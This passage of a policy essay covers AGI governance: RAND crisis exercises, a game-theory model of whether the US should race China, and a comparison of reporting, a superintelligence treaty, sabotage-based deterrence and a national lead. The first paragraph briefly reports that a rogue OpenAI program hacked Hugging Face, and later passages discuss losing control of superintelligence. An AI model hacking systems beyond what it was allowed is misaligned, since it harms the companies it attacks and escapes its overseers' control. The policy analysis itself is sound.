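These results are weaker evidence about officials than the participants' roles suggest, because only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. Most of the others were analysts. RAND also designed the scenario to conceal the attacker's identity, so it is not surprising that participants wanted better ways to identify attackers. The lack of shutdown plans is a more useful finding, because a government can check whether it has any. The scenario also seems less far-fetched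 than it did in 2025, because a rogue OpenAI program has now hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

RAND later involved more people, running ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which describes that exercise, urged governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately. The Federation of American Scientists reported in January 2026 that participants at an American meeting that included two members of Congress broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious risks even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

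### When racing makes sense

Many of the participants' disagreements came down to whether the United States should race China or cooperate with it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse this choice as a game between two countries. Each country decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI carefully or to race. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. The model has four numbers:

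- **A** is the value of getting AGI first.
- **B** is the value of getting it second.
- **c** is the harm that both countries suffer if either one races.
- **x** is a careful country's chance of being first when its rival races.

If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. Racing against a careful rival is worthwhile if:

**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. That increase is worth 16 units, so the outcome depends on whether the harm is above or below 16. The table gives one country's expected result.

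| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It races, its rival is careful | 66 | 46 |
| It is careful, its rival races | 34 | 14 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

When the harm is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each if both had been cautious. When the harm is 30, neither country gains by racing if the other is cautious. But if one expects the other to race, it will race too, because it will suffer the harm anyway. Cooperation then depends on trust, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to verify each other's behaviour.

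An intelligence explosion could encourage countries to race, because a lasting lead would make coming first more valuable, or to be cautious, because the risk of losing control would be greater. The model can't be used to determine which effect is larger, and it assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that one racing country causes as much harm as two, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. In the example, if the harm were 30 with one country racing but 60 with both, a country facing a racing rival would do better to stay careful, with a payoff of 14 rather than zero from joining the race.

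In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn something from AI until it does. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that races alone earns 2 units more per round than it would if both were careful. If the other numbers are unchanged and each country must stick to its first choice, the harm now has to exceed 34 for caution to be stable. This is discouraging, because companies already earn a lot by improving their models quickly. Threatening to race if the other country does can help keep both careful, but only if each can tell when the other has broken its word.

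*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result with a different RAND model. In this model, cooperation gives the two countries the most economic growth, but each does best individually by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes their rivalry worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

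### Four proposals compared

| | What triggers it | Who must agree | What must be observable | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated AI research | A law or a company's promise, followed by regular reports | One country's lawmakers, or the companies | How much research AI does, and how fast models improve | Companies pick flattering measures, or nobody acts on a warning |
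| A treaty to halt superintelligence | An agreement before anyone builds it | The United States and China, then most other countries with AI chips | Chips, large training runs and some research | A hidden site or more efficient methods get around the limits |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival's attempt to gain lasting dominance | Nobody formally | How close the rival is, and what it intends | A false alarm starts a conflict, or a breakthrough goes unnoticed |
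| A national lead | Nothing; it can start at once | Nobody abroad | The size of the lead | Rivals steal the technology or speed up, and safety suffers |

**Reporting** is the easiest to start, because one country can require it of its own companies. A report could cover how much research AI does without close supervision, how fast models are improving and which work still needs people. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine such evidence if a company gives them access, though the public version left much of it out. Confidential reports to a government would solve part of that problem.

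Speed is a harder problem. METR's review took eleven weeks, but in the growth example with r = 1.2, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes about seven weeks, so a review would be out of date before it was finished. Regular reports would therefore need to start early, with an agreed level of automation at which officials must respond. The reports would not by themselves slow a company down.

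**A treaty** could slow every company at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and supervise clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents. People could keep using existing models. Unsupervised clusters would pose little risk of a large training run, because 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

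The limit is very strict. DeepSeek's V3 used over three times as much compute as it allows, and GPT-4 used about 20 times as much. More efficient algorithms could undermine the limit. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Google DeepMind's researchers estimate, a training run at the limit could match one that used 27 times as much compute three years earlier, which is more than GPT-4 used. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Compliance with this ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a few people can work on an algorithm anywhere.

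The treaty's immediate obstacle is political. Trump has rejected international control, and a coalition without the United States would exclude most of the world's AI compute. The draft could still be useful if a serious accident changed leaders' minds, because governments would not have to design a system from scratch during a crisis.

**Deterrence by sabotage** needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no country could safely let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, or lose control of it. A country that saw a rival making such an attempt would sabotage it, perhaps with a cyberattack on a training run or, at worst, a strike on a data centre, and this threat would deter every country from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues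 think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on clear stages of escalation, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this proposal requires a country to act before its rival succeeds. The commentator in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) thinks neither side could reliably tell when to act, for four reasons:

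- Chips and data centres reveal little about better algorithms, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories and sites would need watching.
- The spying could itself provoke a crisis, or help the spy's own country catch up.

If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, for example, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to.

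Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They consider espionage against AI projects relatively easy, want measures that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and expect AI to help with verification later. Their argument about espionage is stronger for American laboratories, whose security is often poor, than for Chinese ones, which the AI Frontiers commentator considers harder to infiltrate. China might therefore know when to threaten the United States, while American officials would have to guess when to threaten China. The verification tools also do not exist yet, and a country might need them before they are developed.

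Other critics doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that it is not credible without the use of nuclear weapons. The Gladstone AI study suggests that a cheap attack could put one data centre out of action for months, so limited sabotage seems feasible. But a large programme has many sites, and a delay of months would not stop it permanently. A country attacked in this way would also have a strong reason to hide any further work.

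**Keeping a national lead** is the proposal closest to current American policy. Supporters hope that a country well ahead of its rivals could set the rules, or slow down when the work became dangerous. But American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause could last only months, and less if rivals stole the model. If the lead grew too large, it would also conflict with deterrence by sabotage, because the rival would have more reason to attack. A central national project would make the leader's aim and the main targets for an attack easier to identify.

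*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an alternative to these four. It recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive whichever course AI takes. The United States would not try to win the race or restrict its pace. This strategy would not prevent anyone from losing control of a superintelligence, but it requires no agreement with China and no exact knowledge of China's progress.
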